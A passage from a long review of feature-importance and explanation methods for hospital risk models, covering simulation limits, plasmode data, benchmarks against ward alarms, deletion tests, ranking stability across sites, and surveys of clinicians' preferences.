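Here $\psi$ is the true importance, $\phi$ is the importance in the fitted model and $\hat\phi$ is the estimate. The difference between $\psi$ and $\phi$ comes from the model, and the difference between $\phi$ and $\hat\phi$ comes from the importance calculation. The study reports only the total difference between $\psi$ and $\hat\phi$, so a hospital with a poor ranking could not tell whether to change the model or the importance method.

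### What the simulations leave out

A method that fails on clean, simulated data is a poor choice for a hospital. Success on such data is weaker evidence that a method will work there, because hospital records contain difficulties that these simulations don't.

The simulated outcomes are much easier to predict than readmission in Adisa's study. A perfect model could explain 80 percent of the variation in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's tables, while Adisa's readmission model reduced the average squared error by only about 1 percent compared with giving every patient the same risk. This is partly because a yes-or-no outcome is harder to predict than a continuous score. Still, even an excellent ranking method has little to describe when the model has learned so little.

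Outcomes in hospitals are also rare. Each simulated row has a continuous outcome, so 1,000 rows provide 1,000 informative results. In the Danish sepsis data, 2.44 percent of admissions involved sepsis, so 1,000 admissions would include about 24 cases. Developers often add artificial cases of the rare outcome before training, which can change the ranking. *Synthesizing Electronic Health Records for Predictive Models in Low-Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)* describes a random forest in which being over 60 was the most important feature by SHAP. After the researchers added cases with SMOTE, which creates new patients by blending existing ones, age fell to fifth, behind four diagnoses on admission.

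Missing values carry information in a hospital. A doctor orders a lactate test because a patient looks ill, so the order itself may predict death regardless of the result. The simulated tables have no missing values, and Katakam, Uçar and Hajiramezanali, and Shaninah and colleagues all deleted rows with missing values from real tables. Deleting every patient without a lactate result would remove many of the healthier ones. None of the tests shows whether a ranking method can separate the effect of ordering a test from the effect of its result.

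Simulated rows are also independent, with one value per feature. In ward data, one patient contributes many rows at irregular intervals. Staff measure sicker patients more often, so a ranking that averages over rows gives those patients more weight.

Hospital tables contain many coded categories, such as diagnoses and drugs. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's study used only continuous features, so it could not detect the bias towards many-valued features that Strobl and colleagues found. Codes can also be hard to interpret even when a method ranks them correctly. In *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services Research*, a SHAP analysis showed that children without a common code for behavioral and emotional disorders had a higher predicted intensity of care. The paper's explanation is that children referred for complex care without this code often have a rarer or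 more severe condition.

The simulated formulas used to test how well methods recover a ranking also leave out clinicians' treatment decisions. In the Pittsburgh pneumonia data, asthma appeared to be protective because staff treated those patients intensively. A simulation can include such a response, as Carriero and colleagues showed with insulin prescriptions. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen state that their true importances describe prediction, not the effects of changing a feature. A method could therefore score perfectly on their test and still rank a harmless drug first.

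### Real patients with simulated outcomes

Semi-synthetic data, which statisticians call plasmode data, fill some of these gaps. *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* describes how researchers draw patients at random from a real table, keep their features unchanged, and generate a new outcome from a formula of their own. The researchers therefore know the true effects, and the data still have the correlations, odd distributions and codes of real patients.

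Several studies have simulated data from medical records, mostly to test estimates of treatment effects. *Causal Forests Versus Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighting* started from 9,981 people who had pancreas surgery in US hospitals. *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* (2025) used the records of 50,337 people and set the share who had the event at 15 percent in one version and 5 percent in another. *Targeted learning* (2022) removed 5, 15 or 25 percent of outcomes, with the chance of removal depending on patients' characteristics. Researchers could use the same techniques to test feature rankings, but missing laboratory values would need a separate rule.

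*Using Background Knowledge from Preceding Studies* has a setting closer to that of hospital risk models. It treated a real clinical dataset as the whole population, drew smaller studies from it, and compared ways of choosing features for a random forest. But it judged these methods by the accuracy of the final predictions, not by how well a ranking matched a known truth.

*Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (2022) scored importance methods on real features, including cancer gene data and records of twin births. The models estimated how much a treatment would help each person, and the test measured how well each method identified the features that drive this benefit. SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave nearly identical results, leaving out one feature at a time did slightly worse, and permutation importance did much worse. Permutation importance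 shuffles feature values, which creates impossible patients when features are correlated. This may explain its poor result here, although it correctly ranked the uncorrelated features in the XTab test.

Real features also make the true importance values harder to calculate. Researchers still know which features they put into the formula, so they can score structural importance. But Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used the mathematics of the normal distribution to calculate exact Shapley and conditional values. With real patients, researchers would have to estimate those values, so the reference would contain errors.

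*REFINE2* (2021) warns that the choice of formula can also make methods that resemble it look better than they should. For instance, if researchers generate deaths with a logistic regression, a logistic regression will probably recover the ranking best, even if it performs poorly on real deaths. *Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (2023) adds that an artificial outcome can weaken or erase the real links between features and outcomes. In real data, patients on noradrenaline may die more often because doctors give it to those in shock. Simulated deaths will reflect that link only if the researchers include it in the formula.

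## How the rankings behave on hospital records

Hospital records contain no true ranking of feature importance, so researchers test rankings indirectly. Some compare the ranking with something the hospital recorded later. Others delete the top-ranked readings to see whether the prediction changes, or check whether a second model or data from another hospital produces the same ranking. These tests measure different things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

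### A test against the alarm that followed

*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) examined models that predict ward alarms at Princess Alexandra Hospital in Brisbane. The hospital's system raises a "red flag" when a patient on an adult ward deteriorates, and it records which measurement set it off, such as blood pressure, pulse, oxygen saturation or breathing rate. The models predicted whether a red flag would occur in the next eight hours, using the vital signs, summaries of each one (its minimum or slope, for example), age, sex and the length of stay so far.

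Brankovic and colleagues explained a boosted-tree model with SHAP and a neural network with both SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition. For every red flag that a model predicted correctly, they compared the top feature in the explanation with the vital sign that set off the flag. Any summary of that vital sign counted as a match, so the lowest oxygen saturation matched a flag set off by oxygen saturation.

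| Model and explanation | Matches, all cases | Cases with an administrative feature on top | Matches, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% | about 76% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | about 79% |
| Neural network, Deep Taylor | 73% | 2.7% | about 75% |

The last column follows from the first two and agrees with the 75 to 80 percent that Brankovic and colleagues report. The boosted trees look much worse in the first column because SHAP often ranked length of stay first, and length of stay cannot set off an alarm. When the top feature was a vital sign, it was the right one about as often as for the neural network. A long stay may well raise a patient's risk, so those explanations could be faithful to the model, but they don't give a nurse anything to check at the bedside.

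The global rankings agreed much more than the explanations for single patients did. Length of stay and oxygen saturation were among the top three features globally for all three combinations in the table, and also for a logistic regression. For single patients, all the methods named the same top feature in 84 percent of the deterioration cases, the same top two (in either order) in 20 percent, and the same top three in under 3 percent. A doctor who sees a chart of the top three features would therefore almost always have seen a different chart with at least one other method.

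Even the 84 percent agreement figure warrants some caution. An administrative feature came first in 37 percent of cases with boosted trees, compared with 2.7 percent with Deep Taylor Decomposition. If both percentages covered the same patients, the two methods could agree on the top feature in at most about 66 percent of cases, so the 84 percent presumably comes from a different set of cases.

Brankovic and colleagues also used SHAP to compare the direction of each feature's contribution in the boosted trees and the neural network. The two models agreed on whether the leading feature raised or lowered the predicted risk in 99 percent of cases. Agreement was 86 percent for the top five features and 58 percent across all features. Many lower-ranked features probably have contributions close to zero, so their direction matters little.

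The models used a second dataset, of children's hospital stays, to predict readmission within 30 days. Every method ranked the number of previous stays first overall. For individual patients, however, the methods agreed on the top feature in only 55 percent of cases and on the top two in less than 1 percent. The rankings could not be checked against an outside reference because the records did not identify the cause of a readmission.

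### Whether an alarm is a fair reference

A major advantage of the alarm over agreement between methods is that it is produced without any explanation method. It also corresponds to something ward staff want to know, namely which vital sign is about to become dangerous.

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still fail the test. Suppose a patient with pneumonia is breathing fast at noon, and the model predicts a red flag for that reason. At five o'clock the patient's blood pressure falls and triggers the red flag. The prediction was right and the explanation described it correctly, but the test counts a mismatch because it compares an explanation of the model's inputs at noon with a change in the patient's body five hours later.

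An explanation can also match without describing the model. A vital sign already close to its alarm threshold is the most likely to cross it, so a rule that always names the most abnormal reading might match quite often. A rule that always names the most common trigger might do so too. Brankovic and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is hard to judge whether 73 percent is good.

The test also leaves out false alarms, because they have no trigger to compare with. CHARTwatch in Toronto had about three false alarms for every true one, and a doctor deciding whether to act on an alert would most need a good explanation when the alarm is false.

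Brankovic and colleagues argue that an explanation may help a clinician who knows little about a patient even if it is right only half the time. That seems optimistic, since the clinician cannot tell whether a given explanation is right. The journal version by Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (2024), is more critical. It concludes that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide interventions, though they may help developers find faults in a model.

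### Other outside references

Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, ran a similar test before the Brisbane study, which describes itself as the first benchmark of its kind. They used MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston records, and trained a neural network to detect acute kidney injury, defined by a rule as a rise in creatinine or a low urine volume. Because the network was detecting a condition that was already present, the right explanation was known to be any recent creatinine or urine reading.

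The best method, a version of Integrated Gradients, put such a reading first in 55 percent of 100 patients, compared with 30 percent for attention weights and an expected 10 percent for random choice. That is low for a task whose answer is a two-line rule. It could mean that the network learned to use other signs of kidney injury or that the method described the network badly, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

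In their second test, an intensive care doctor and two medical students reviewed the charts of 40 patients whose predicted risk of death had jumped between the morning round and the evening handover. For each new result that a method had picked, they rated how strongly it indicated that the patient had got worse.

The raters endorsed 57 percent of the top three results from the adapted Integrated Gradients, against 24 percent of results picked at random. The adapted method uses the patient's own values at the doctor's last visit as its baseline. In one patient with presumed sepsis, it highlighted a mean blood pressure of 74, which is only slightly low, but the patient's pressure had been 95 for hours before that.

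A much simpler method did almost as well. It ranked each result by how strongly values in that range are associated with death across all the records, and the raters endorsed 52 percent of its choices. This method doesn't use the neural network, so doctors can find a list convincing even when it contains no information about why the model raised its estimate. The other explanations were based on the neural network, but a different model issued the alerts, and Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to those alerts.

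*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test of whether the readings that each method marks as important are also the ones that SOFA, a standard score of organ failure, would treat as severe. The test used the first 48 hours of intensive care stays, 28,626 from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. The measure was AUROC, here the probability that a severe reading gets a higher importance than one that is not severe.

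Across five types of neural network and eight explanation methods, the averages ranged from 0.49 to 0.63, compared with 0.50 for random importance scores. An adaptation of SHAP for time series scored between 0.51 and 0.52. These averages cover three outcomes, and organ failure predicts death better than it predicts readmission or a long stay. For death alone, on one network, the best method scored 0.76, but Integrated Gradients scored only 0.57.

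Yeo and colleagues also scored each method's faithfulness by measuring how far predictions moved when they replaced the top-ranked readings. The WinIT method agreed best with SOFA on two of the five networks, but its faithfulness score on both was less than half that of the leading method. Explanations that look medically sensible don't always describe the network accurately, so a hospital that chooses a method by asking doctors which list looks right may choose a less faithful one.

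### Deleting the top-ranked readings

On real records, faithfulness is easier to test than population importance, because a researcher can change the inputs and run the model again. *What went wrong and when?* (2020) ran this kind of test on records from about 40,000 intensive care patients. In patients whose risk of death had changed sharply, deleting the 50 top-ranked observations lowered the model's AUROC by 0.133 when the paper's own method ranked them, and by 0.068 and 0.095 when two simpler methods did. A larger drop means the method found observations the model relied on more.

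The most systematic recent test is a reproducibility study by Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They trained three neural networks on MIMIC-IV to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), giving nine combinations of model and task. Two of the networks used attention. They explained about 1,000 predictions per task with six methods, using random scores for comparison.

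The study combined two measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability falls after deleting the features a method ranks as important, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls after deleting the features ranked as unimportant, so lower is better. The table shows the number of combinations in which each method scored better than random importance and better than Integrated Gradients.

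| Method | Better than random | Better than Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weighted by gradients (Chefer) | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The Chefer method multiplies attention weights by their gradients, so it applies only to the two networks with attention. In tests by Yeo and colleagues, plain attention weights were less faithful than Integrated Gradients on three of four networks.

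Three published methods that researchers have used did worse than random scores on some tasks. Fan and colleagues call them too unreliable to trust. They also advise against KernelSHAP and LIME because both are slow. Explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take an estimated 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated Gradients is 36 percent faster than LIME, and the Chefer method is about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients.

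Those times matter for an audit of a whole hospital's patients, but much less at the bedside. Three hundred hours for 137,778 patients is about 8 seconds each, so a ward of 84 patients, like the one in Toronto, would need about 11 minutes for each update. The estimate doesn't apply to TreeSHAP, which is much faster.

Deletion tests have a weakness specific to hospital records. When a researcher deletes a lactate result, the model may treat the patient as someone whose doctor never ordered the test, and such patients are usually healthier. Part of the fall in predicted risk would then come from the apparent lack of a test order rather than the loss of the value itself. Yeo and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing the deleted reading with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable.

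### Same patients, different rankings

Most published rankings come from one model trained once. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and some rankings from clinical data are unstable.

In *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) trained many neural networks of the same kind, each on a random resample of the same people. One dataset, from the Framingham Heart Study of residents of a Massachusetts town, had 4,434 participants and only six features. In one network, diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors of heart disease by SHAP. In others they ranked lower, and in some they ranked at the bottom. The two pressures rise and fall together, so a network can use either, and with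 only six features, a drop of a few places can put a feature at the bottom.

The risk estimates also varied between networks. In a dataset of 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients, an ordinary network's predictions differed by an average of 9 percentage points from the median prediction of 200 resampled networks. Matijevic and Yau propose training a single network with a penalty for deviating from the resampled ones, which reduced the difference to 7 points and left AUROC about the same. The SHAP values of the ordinary and penalized networks had a correlation of only 0.53 on this dataset, compared with 0.86 and 0.92 on the two other clinical datasets.

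One argument for using a single stable network is that it is easier to interpret than an average of 200 networks that use the features differently. Its single ranking is easier to read, but the other networks fitted the data about equally well, and a reader who sees only that ranking cannot tell that blood pressure might have come last in another network.

Long lists of diagnosis codes are somewhat more stable. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) selected the 100 most useful codes for predicting opioid use disorder and repeated the selection on resampled patients. It measured overlap as the number of codes on both lists divided by the number on either. The average overlap was 0.77 for SHAP with boosted trees (about 87 shared codes out of 100), 0.69 for an elastic net (about 82), and 0.98 for a score based on a neural network's sensitivity to its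 inputs. High stability is not evidence of accuracy, since a method that always chose the first 100 codes in alphabetical order would score 1.

Different types of model can rank features very differently even when they predict about equally well. Girardi, Vagenas and colleagues (2021), in *On the explainability of hospitalization prediction on a large COVID-19 patient dataset*, predicted which of 110,996 Americans with COVID-19 would be hospitalized. A random forest and a neural network performed similarly but shared only 12 of their top 35 features by SHAP. Laboratory values and vital signs made up 60 percent of the random forest's list and 6 percent of the neural network's.

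The way Girardi and colleagues handled missing values may explain part of this. Staff had recorded a creatinine result for roughly one in eight of the patients who stayed at home and about three-quarters of those admitted to hospital. The researchers filled the gaps with the median, so any other value meant that someone had ordered the test, and a tree can isolate a single value more easily than a neural network can. When they removed everything recorded in the last day before admission, most laboratory values disappeared and the two lists shared 25 of 35 features.

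According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Stenwig and colleagues compared several models that predict death in intensive care and found that the models' SHAP rankings often differed from one another and from accepted medical knowledge.

### Other hospitals and later years

The widest comparison between hospitals is a study of acute kidney injury, *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020). The researchers built a boosted-tree model on 153,821 stays at the University of Kansas Medical Center and tested it at five other US health systems. The model's AUROC for predicting moderate to severe injury in the next 48 hours was 0.81 on later patients in Kansas and between 0.68 and 0.80 elsewhere. The researchers then retrained the model at each site and compared the rankings.

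Six features, including creatinine, age and body mass index, were important at all six sites. Many others mattered at only one or two, often because the sites' record systems differed. The second most important feature in Kansas was a code for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. None of the other five sites used that code, because each recorded the drug at a different level of detail. If one of them had installed the Kansas model unchanged, the model would have treated every patient as if they had never received vancomycin.

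In a version of the model without creatinine and urea, haemoglobin had opposite effects at two sites and no significant effect at the other four. Song and colleagues suspect that the cause was a systematic difference in the levels recorded for severe cases. A global ranking by effect size would have listed haemoglobin as important at both sites without showing that its effects were opposite.

Rankings match more often at the top of the list. *Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals* (2021) fitted separate boosted-tree models for three hospitals, and age ranked first in all three.

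Song and colleagues also found a practical use for the ranking. They calculated how much the distribution of the top features differed between Kansas and each new site. With the 13 top-ranked features, this difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the loss of AUROC, and the fitted line was

$$\Delta\text{AUROC}=-0.018+0.344\,d$$

where $d$ is the measured difference. A hospital with $d=0.2$ would expect to lose about 0.05, which would take the model from 0.81 to about 0.76. The line rests on only five hospitals, but when Song and colleagues repeated the exercise with each site as the starting point and with other kinds of model, 16 of 18 versions had a correlation above 0.9. A hospital could thus compare 13 columns with the developer's data before deciding whether to run a full validation or retrain the model.

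The same idea should work over time, though there is less evidence for it. Song and colleagues trained their model on earlier years and tested it on patients admitted from 2017 onward, but they compared accuracy, not rankings. In principle, a hospital could keep the model and the background patients fixed and calculate the average SHAP values every month. With TreeSHAP, a change in the ranking would then have to come from the patients or their records. If lactate suddenly fell from second place to twentieth, the laboratory might have changed the code for that test.

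This kind of monitoring would miss a change in how patients' measurements relate to their outcomes. If a new treatment halved sepsis deaths, the model would still add the same amount of risk for high lactate, so its SHAP values would stay the same while its predictions became far too high. Only comparing predicted with actual deaths would reveal the error.

### Finding variables that mislead

Rankings have been most convincing as a tool for developers looking for faults in a model. In the classic example, the Pittsburgh pneumonia data, asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. A SHAP chart that includes the direction of each contribution could expose a pattern like this in a boosted-tree model by showing asthma patients clustered on the low-risk side.

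Hardt and colleagues found similar patterns in intensive care. In one patient, a breath volume of 500 ml was associated with high risk, although 500 ml is normal. Staff record the volume mainly for patients on a ventilator, and they often set the machine to 500 ml in the more serious cases. Another explanation listed an oxygen level of 100 percent as a sign of danger, probably because ventilated patients often have such levels. In the Kansas model, a chest X-ray raised the odds of kidney injury by a factor of 1.3. X-rays don't harm the kidneys, but patients who had one were much more likely to be in intensive care or on a ventilator.

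None of these patterns is necessarily a fault. A chest X-ray is a legitimate sign that a patient is seriously ill, and a model may predict better with it. Relying on it becomes a problem if the hospital changes its policy on X-rays, or if a doctor reads the importance chart as a list of causes. In the Australian readmission models, an elective status of "not assigned" ranked third in two of the four lists. That value might mean a particular kind of admission or a blank field on a form, and someone who knows the hospital's records would have to find out which.

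Removing a suspicious variable often changes less than a developer expects. Creatinine partly defines kidney injury, so Song and colleagues retrained their model without creatinine and urea. The AUROC for moderate to severe injury in later patients was 0.82 without them and 0.81 with them, because other features carried much of the same information. A developer who deleted the asthma column from the pneumonia data would have the same problem, because the model could still learn the pattern from inhaler prescriptions.

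Leaks of future information can be hard to spot in a ranking. A developer will notice at once if a model of death in hospital ranks a referral to palliative care first. But the Bucharest sepsis model used laboratory values averaged over the whole stay, so half the readings might have come from the patient's last days. The ranking listed ordinary blood tests, whose names gave no sign of this. To find that kind of leak, a developer has to check when each value became available.

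Few teams seem to use explanations for any purpose. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, found an explanation method in only 16 of 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease. Lauritsen and colleagues, however, discussed successive versions of their Danish early warning system with emergency clinicians to make sure that it had learned at least some correlations that doctors already accept. They limited the model to 33 measurements, partly to keep those discussions manageable. Such discussions can show that a model has missed something obvious, but they would probably miss a pattern that looks medically reasonable but comes from the way the hospital works.

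A feature list that suits a busy doctor may not suit a developer checking a model for errors like the asthma one. Hardt and colleagues showed their raters only results from an approved list of laboratory tests and vital signs. They left out drugs such as noradrenaline, which accompanies a high risk of death without causing it, and variation in red blood cell size, which models often use but doctors find hard to interpret. Leaving these out makes sense at the bedside, but the developer needs to see them.

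## What clinicians say about the explanations

Hardt and colleagues decided in advance which results their raters would see. Other researchers have shown doctors and nurses several kinds of explanation and asked which they prefer.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 39 people who work in critical care or hospital medicine at two US university health systems. Of the 38 who gave their role, 21 were nurses and 17 were physicians. The survey took 48 minutes on average, and another 23 people started it but did not finish.

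The explanations came from a neural network that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Brown and colleagues trained it on 284,302 admissions in Chicago, using 55 features that staff record at various times during a stay. They then explained its predictions for five patients in three ways:

- An attribution gives every reading a score for how much it moved the prediction. Here the scores came from Integrated Gradients, with the median of 100 training patients as the baseline. Participants saw a small line chart for each of the top features, with red bars at the readings that mattered.
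- A counterfactual shows how the patient's values would have to differ for the prediction to drop below the model's 95th percentile of risk. For one patient, the answer was a slower pulse, slower breathing, less supplementary oxygen and a higher systolic blood pressure.
- A rule lists conditions that are enough to keep the prediction high, almost regardless of the other values. One example required a lactate above 1.4, a breathing rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and any supplementary oxygen.

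For each patient, participants first looked at a table of 13 features and ranked the five that best indicated high risk. They then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order. After each one, they saw their current list again and could change it. Brown and colleagues counted how many features changed place. They also asked participants how strongly they agreed that the explanation had increased their trust in the prediction, had helped them understand the model, and was understandable. Answers ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

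| Average over the five patients | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Explanation was understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features that changed place in the list | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions did best on every measure, but their lead in the ratings was only about a fifth of a point. They also led when participants rated the three types in general at the end of the survey, though the difference was statistically significant only for how much the explanations had influenced them. The written comments favored attributions more strongly, with 15 of 24 positive, compared with 4 of 23 for counterfactuals and 5 of 25 for rules. Still, 18 of the 39 participants wanted to see several types together. Thirty preferred a short list of top features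 to the full list.

The count of changed features is the only measure in the table that doesn't depend on participants' opinions of the explanations, but it is hard to interpret. Participants changed an average of 0.68 features per explanation, so they must have left their list unchanged at least about a third of the time. Any change counted, whether or not it brought the list closer to the model's or made better medical sense. The attribution charts also showed more features than the other two explanations (5.6 on average, against 3.8), which gave participants more candidates to add.

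Brown and colleagues showed participants only high-risk patients. They took five records from the top of the model's risk range, altered some readings to raise the risk further, and had an experienced clinician confirm that the cases were realistic and looked high-risk. Participants also knew that the model had flagged each one. Greater trust is good when the model is right, but the study could not test whether the same charts would also raise trust in a false alarm or help anyone spot one. It also could not test explanations of low scores, which matter when a doctor decides which patient can wait.

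### Other preference studies

Attributions also came first in interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed them a prototype that uses seven blood values to warn of worsening heart failure. Each participant saw the same patient's prediction explained by a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals and a rule with two conditions. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, mostly because they could read a bar chart at a glance.

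Six participants misread the counterfactual table, taking its three alternative scenarios for three points in time. Some of the scenarios were also medically odd. One included a sodium level of 155, well above normal, which a cardiologist called "incompatible with life". The same cardiologist worried that a scenario with higher hemoglobin might prompt someone to give an unnecessary blood transfusion. Ten participants found the rule too simple, and the internist said, "I already knew that. I don't need the AI to restate it." Two people ranked the rule first, though, and eight wanted to combine several types of explanation.

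Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, worked with ten doctors in Pavia, Italy, five from infectious diseases and five from emergency medicine. Each doctor judged ten real COVID-19 patients whom a model had assigned to hospital or home care. The doctors rated three types of explanation, which were a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the variables depend on one another). SHAP was the overall favorite. The infectious disease specialists chose it in 72 percent of cases, but the emergency doctors chose it in only 44 percent. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors already have in their heads.

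Two doctors separately rated how clear and helpful the explanations were for each Pavia patient. No pair of doctors reached even moderate agreement for any of the three methods.

The type of chart also affects how useful clinicians find an explanation. For a model that predicts which intensive care patients will soon need a breathing tube, researchers drew SHAP values over seven hours as a bar chart, a heat map and a force plot, which shows features pushing the risk up or down. The 206 clinicians they surveyed through the online platform Prolific rated the heat map the most useful and the closest to how they work.

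Clinicians' liking for SHAP is also only relative to the alternatives they were offered. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of what hospital staff think of such systems and found that clinicians often struggled to read SHAP plots. In one study they complained of "too many dots". In another, a participant said of the SHAP values, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician". The German cardiologists had an easier task because they saw only seven features, with one bar for each, and had an interviewer to explain the axis.

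### Nurses and doctors

Nurses and doctors often want different things from an explanation. In Brown and colleagues' study, physicians rated explanations as more important after the survey than before it (1.89 against 1.50), while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow protocols more often, and an explanation seldom changes what a protocol requires.

*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split at a German university hospital. The researchers showed four doctors and four nurses a mockup of a system that recommends ventilator settings. The main screen had a warning about unusual input values and a traffic light showing the system's certainty. A second screen held the details, including a chart of the most important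 features.

Both the doctors and the nurses read the importance chart correctly and could say which feature had an importance of 80 percent. The doctors rated it as suitable for everyday work, though one of them wrote, "Importance is not clear. Which consequences should be drawn?" The nurses mostly agreed that it was easy to understand, but they expected that nursing staff would not use it and preferred to have only the main screen. The comparison is a little unfair to the nurses, since the doctors had helped to develop the system and the nurses had never seen it before.

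The doctors firmly rejected a third element, a rule that approximated how the system reached its recommendation. They feared that inexperienced staff would learn rules that nobody had validated, and one wrote "False security". Jung and colleagues then left the rule out of the nurses' session.

Nurses are open to some kinds of explanation. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 US clinicians, 25 of them nurses, about a model that uses intensive care admission notes to predict death in hospital. Because the model reads text instead of a table, two of the four explanations highlighted words in the note, one using LIME and the other attention weights. A third retrieved similar past patients, and the fourth gave reasons in plain sentences for and against the predicted outcome. Fifteen participants liked the written reasons best and 12 preferred LIME.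 Nobody ranked the attention highlights first, and 21 complained that the highlighted words, which included "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome.

A separate language model wrote the popular reasons from the note and the predicted outcome, without access to how the first model had reached its prediction. The reasons could therefore be medically sound but unrelated to why the model predicted death. The unpopular attention highlights were the only explanation taken directly from inside the predicting model. Earlier tests showed that attention is a flawed guide to what a model does, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone which explanation is more faithful. Hou and Wang also screened the examples for obvious errors before showing them, so participants may have seen the methods at their best.

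### Small studies and no bad reviews

Most of this research has few participants. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations for clinical decision support. The studies had 3 to 116 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine had 30 or more. Sixteen studies used questionnaires, five asked clinicians to think aloud while working through cases, four used interviews, one held a focus group, and five combined methods. SHAP was the most common explanation method, appearing in 12 studies.

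A preference is hard to measure with 16 participants. If 10 of the 16 prefer SHAP, the true share among similar clinicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 82 percent.

Gambetti and colleagues classed clinicians' views as positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. The absence of negative ratings is grounds for some suspicion. It is partly due to a strict criterion, since views counted as negative only if clinicians saw the explanations as a barrier to reasonable practice. The review also covered only leading journals and conferences, which may be less likely to publish disappointing prototypes. Researchers often evaluate their own systems with people they know. One of the two interviewers in the German heart failure study had helped to build the prototype, and the doctors who judged the ventilation mockup belonged to a research group involved in the project.

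Small samples are less of a problem when studying what is missing from an explanation. Haas and colleagues heard no substantially new themes after their thirteenth interview, and the same requests recur across studies.

### What clinicians want that a ranking lacks

A heart failure nurse told Haas and colleagues that the SHAP chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. Adding them would be simple but could confuse people, because SHAP compares a patient with other patients, not with healthy values. If the background data came from intensive care patients, the chart could mark a lactate of 3 as too high and also show it reducing the risk. Both would be correct, but the chart would need a sentence to explain why.

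Clinicians also want to see change over time. One cardiologist in the German study said that a steep rise can matter more than a single value. Another said that a risk of 83 percent meant little alone, but a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient at once. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Ten of the 14 asked for physiological trends or similar data they could act on, instead of isolated routine figures. A senior nurse said that length of stay, which often ranked first in the SHAP explanations of the Brisbane alarm model, added little because it was already a well-understood risk.

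A display can meet this request by plotting the readings next to the scores, as Brown and colleagues did, but this is harder when the model does not use trends. The German heart failure model used single laboratory results, so no explanation could have shown that a rise had affected its prediction.

Clinicians most often ask for something they can act on, a request reported in eight of the 16 studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed. Participants wanted recommended next steps, and some wanted the explanation to highlight factors that staff can change. One said, "History of hypertension? You're not going to be able to do anything about that".

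Listing only changeable features would technically satisfy this request but could make the explanation more dangerous. Noradrenaline, which ranked high in the earlier example even though it saved lives, would stay on the list. A counterfactual looks more like advice but has the same flaw, because the change it describes would lower the model's prediction but may do nothing for the patient. One German cardiologist said the SHAP chart would influence medication doses and prompt a search for anemia. Looking for anemia is a reasonable response to a low hemoglobin, but a bar's length is no basis for changing a dose because it doesn't show what the drug would do.

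Clinicians can more safely use a ranking to decide where to look first. Twelve of Rahman's 14 participants described using an explanation this way, as a prompt to review the patient along with everything else they knew. Van Dort and colleagues also report simpler requests that are easy to meet, such as grouping related features, leaving out tiny contributions and giving risks as whole percentages.

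*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis patients in intensive care, found that 64 studies reported some explanation method. Most used it to produce a global ranking of features, and few connected the result to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or clinicians' behavior.

### Why a familiar ranking gets good ratings

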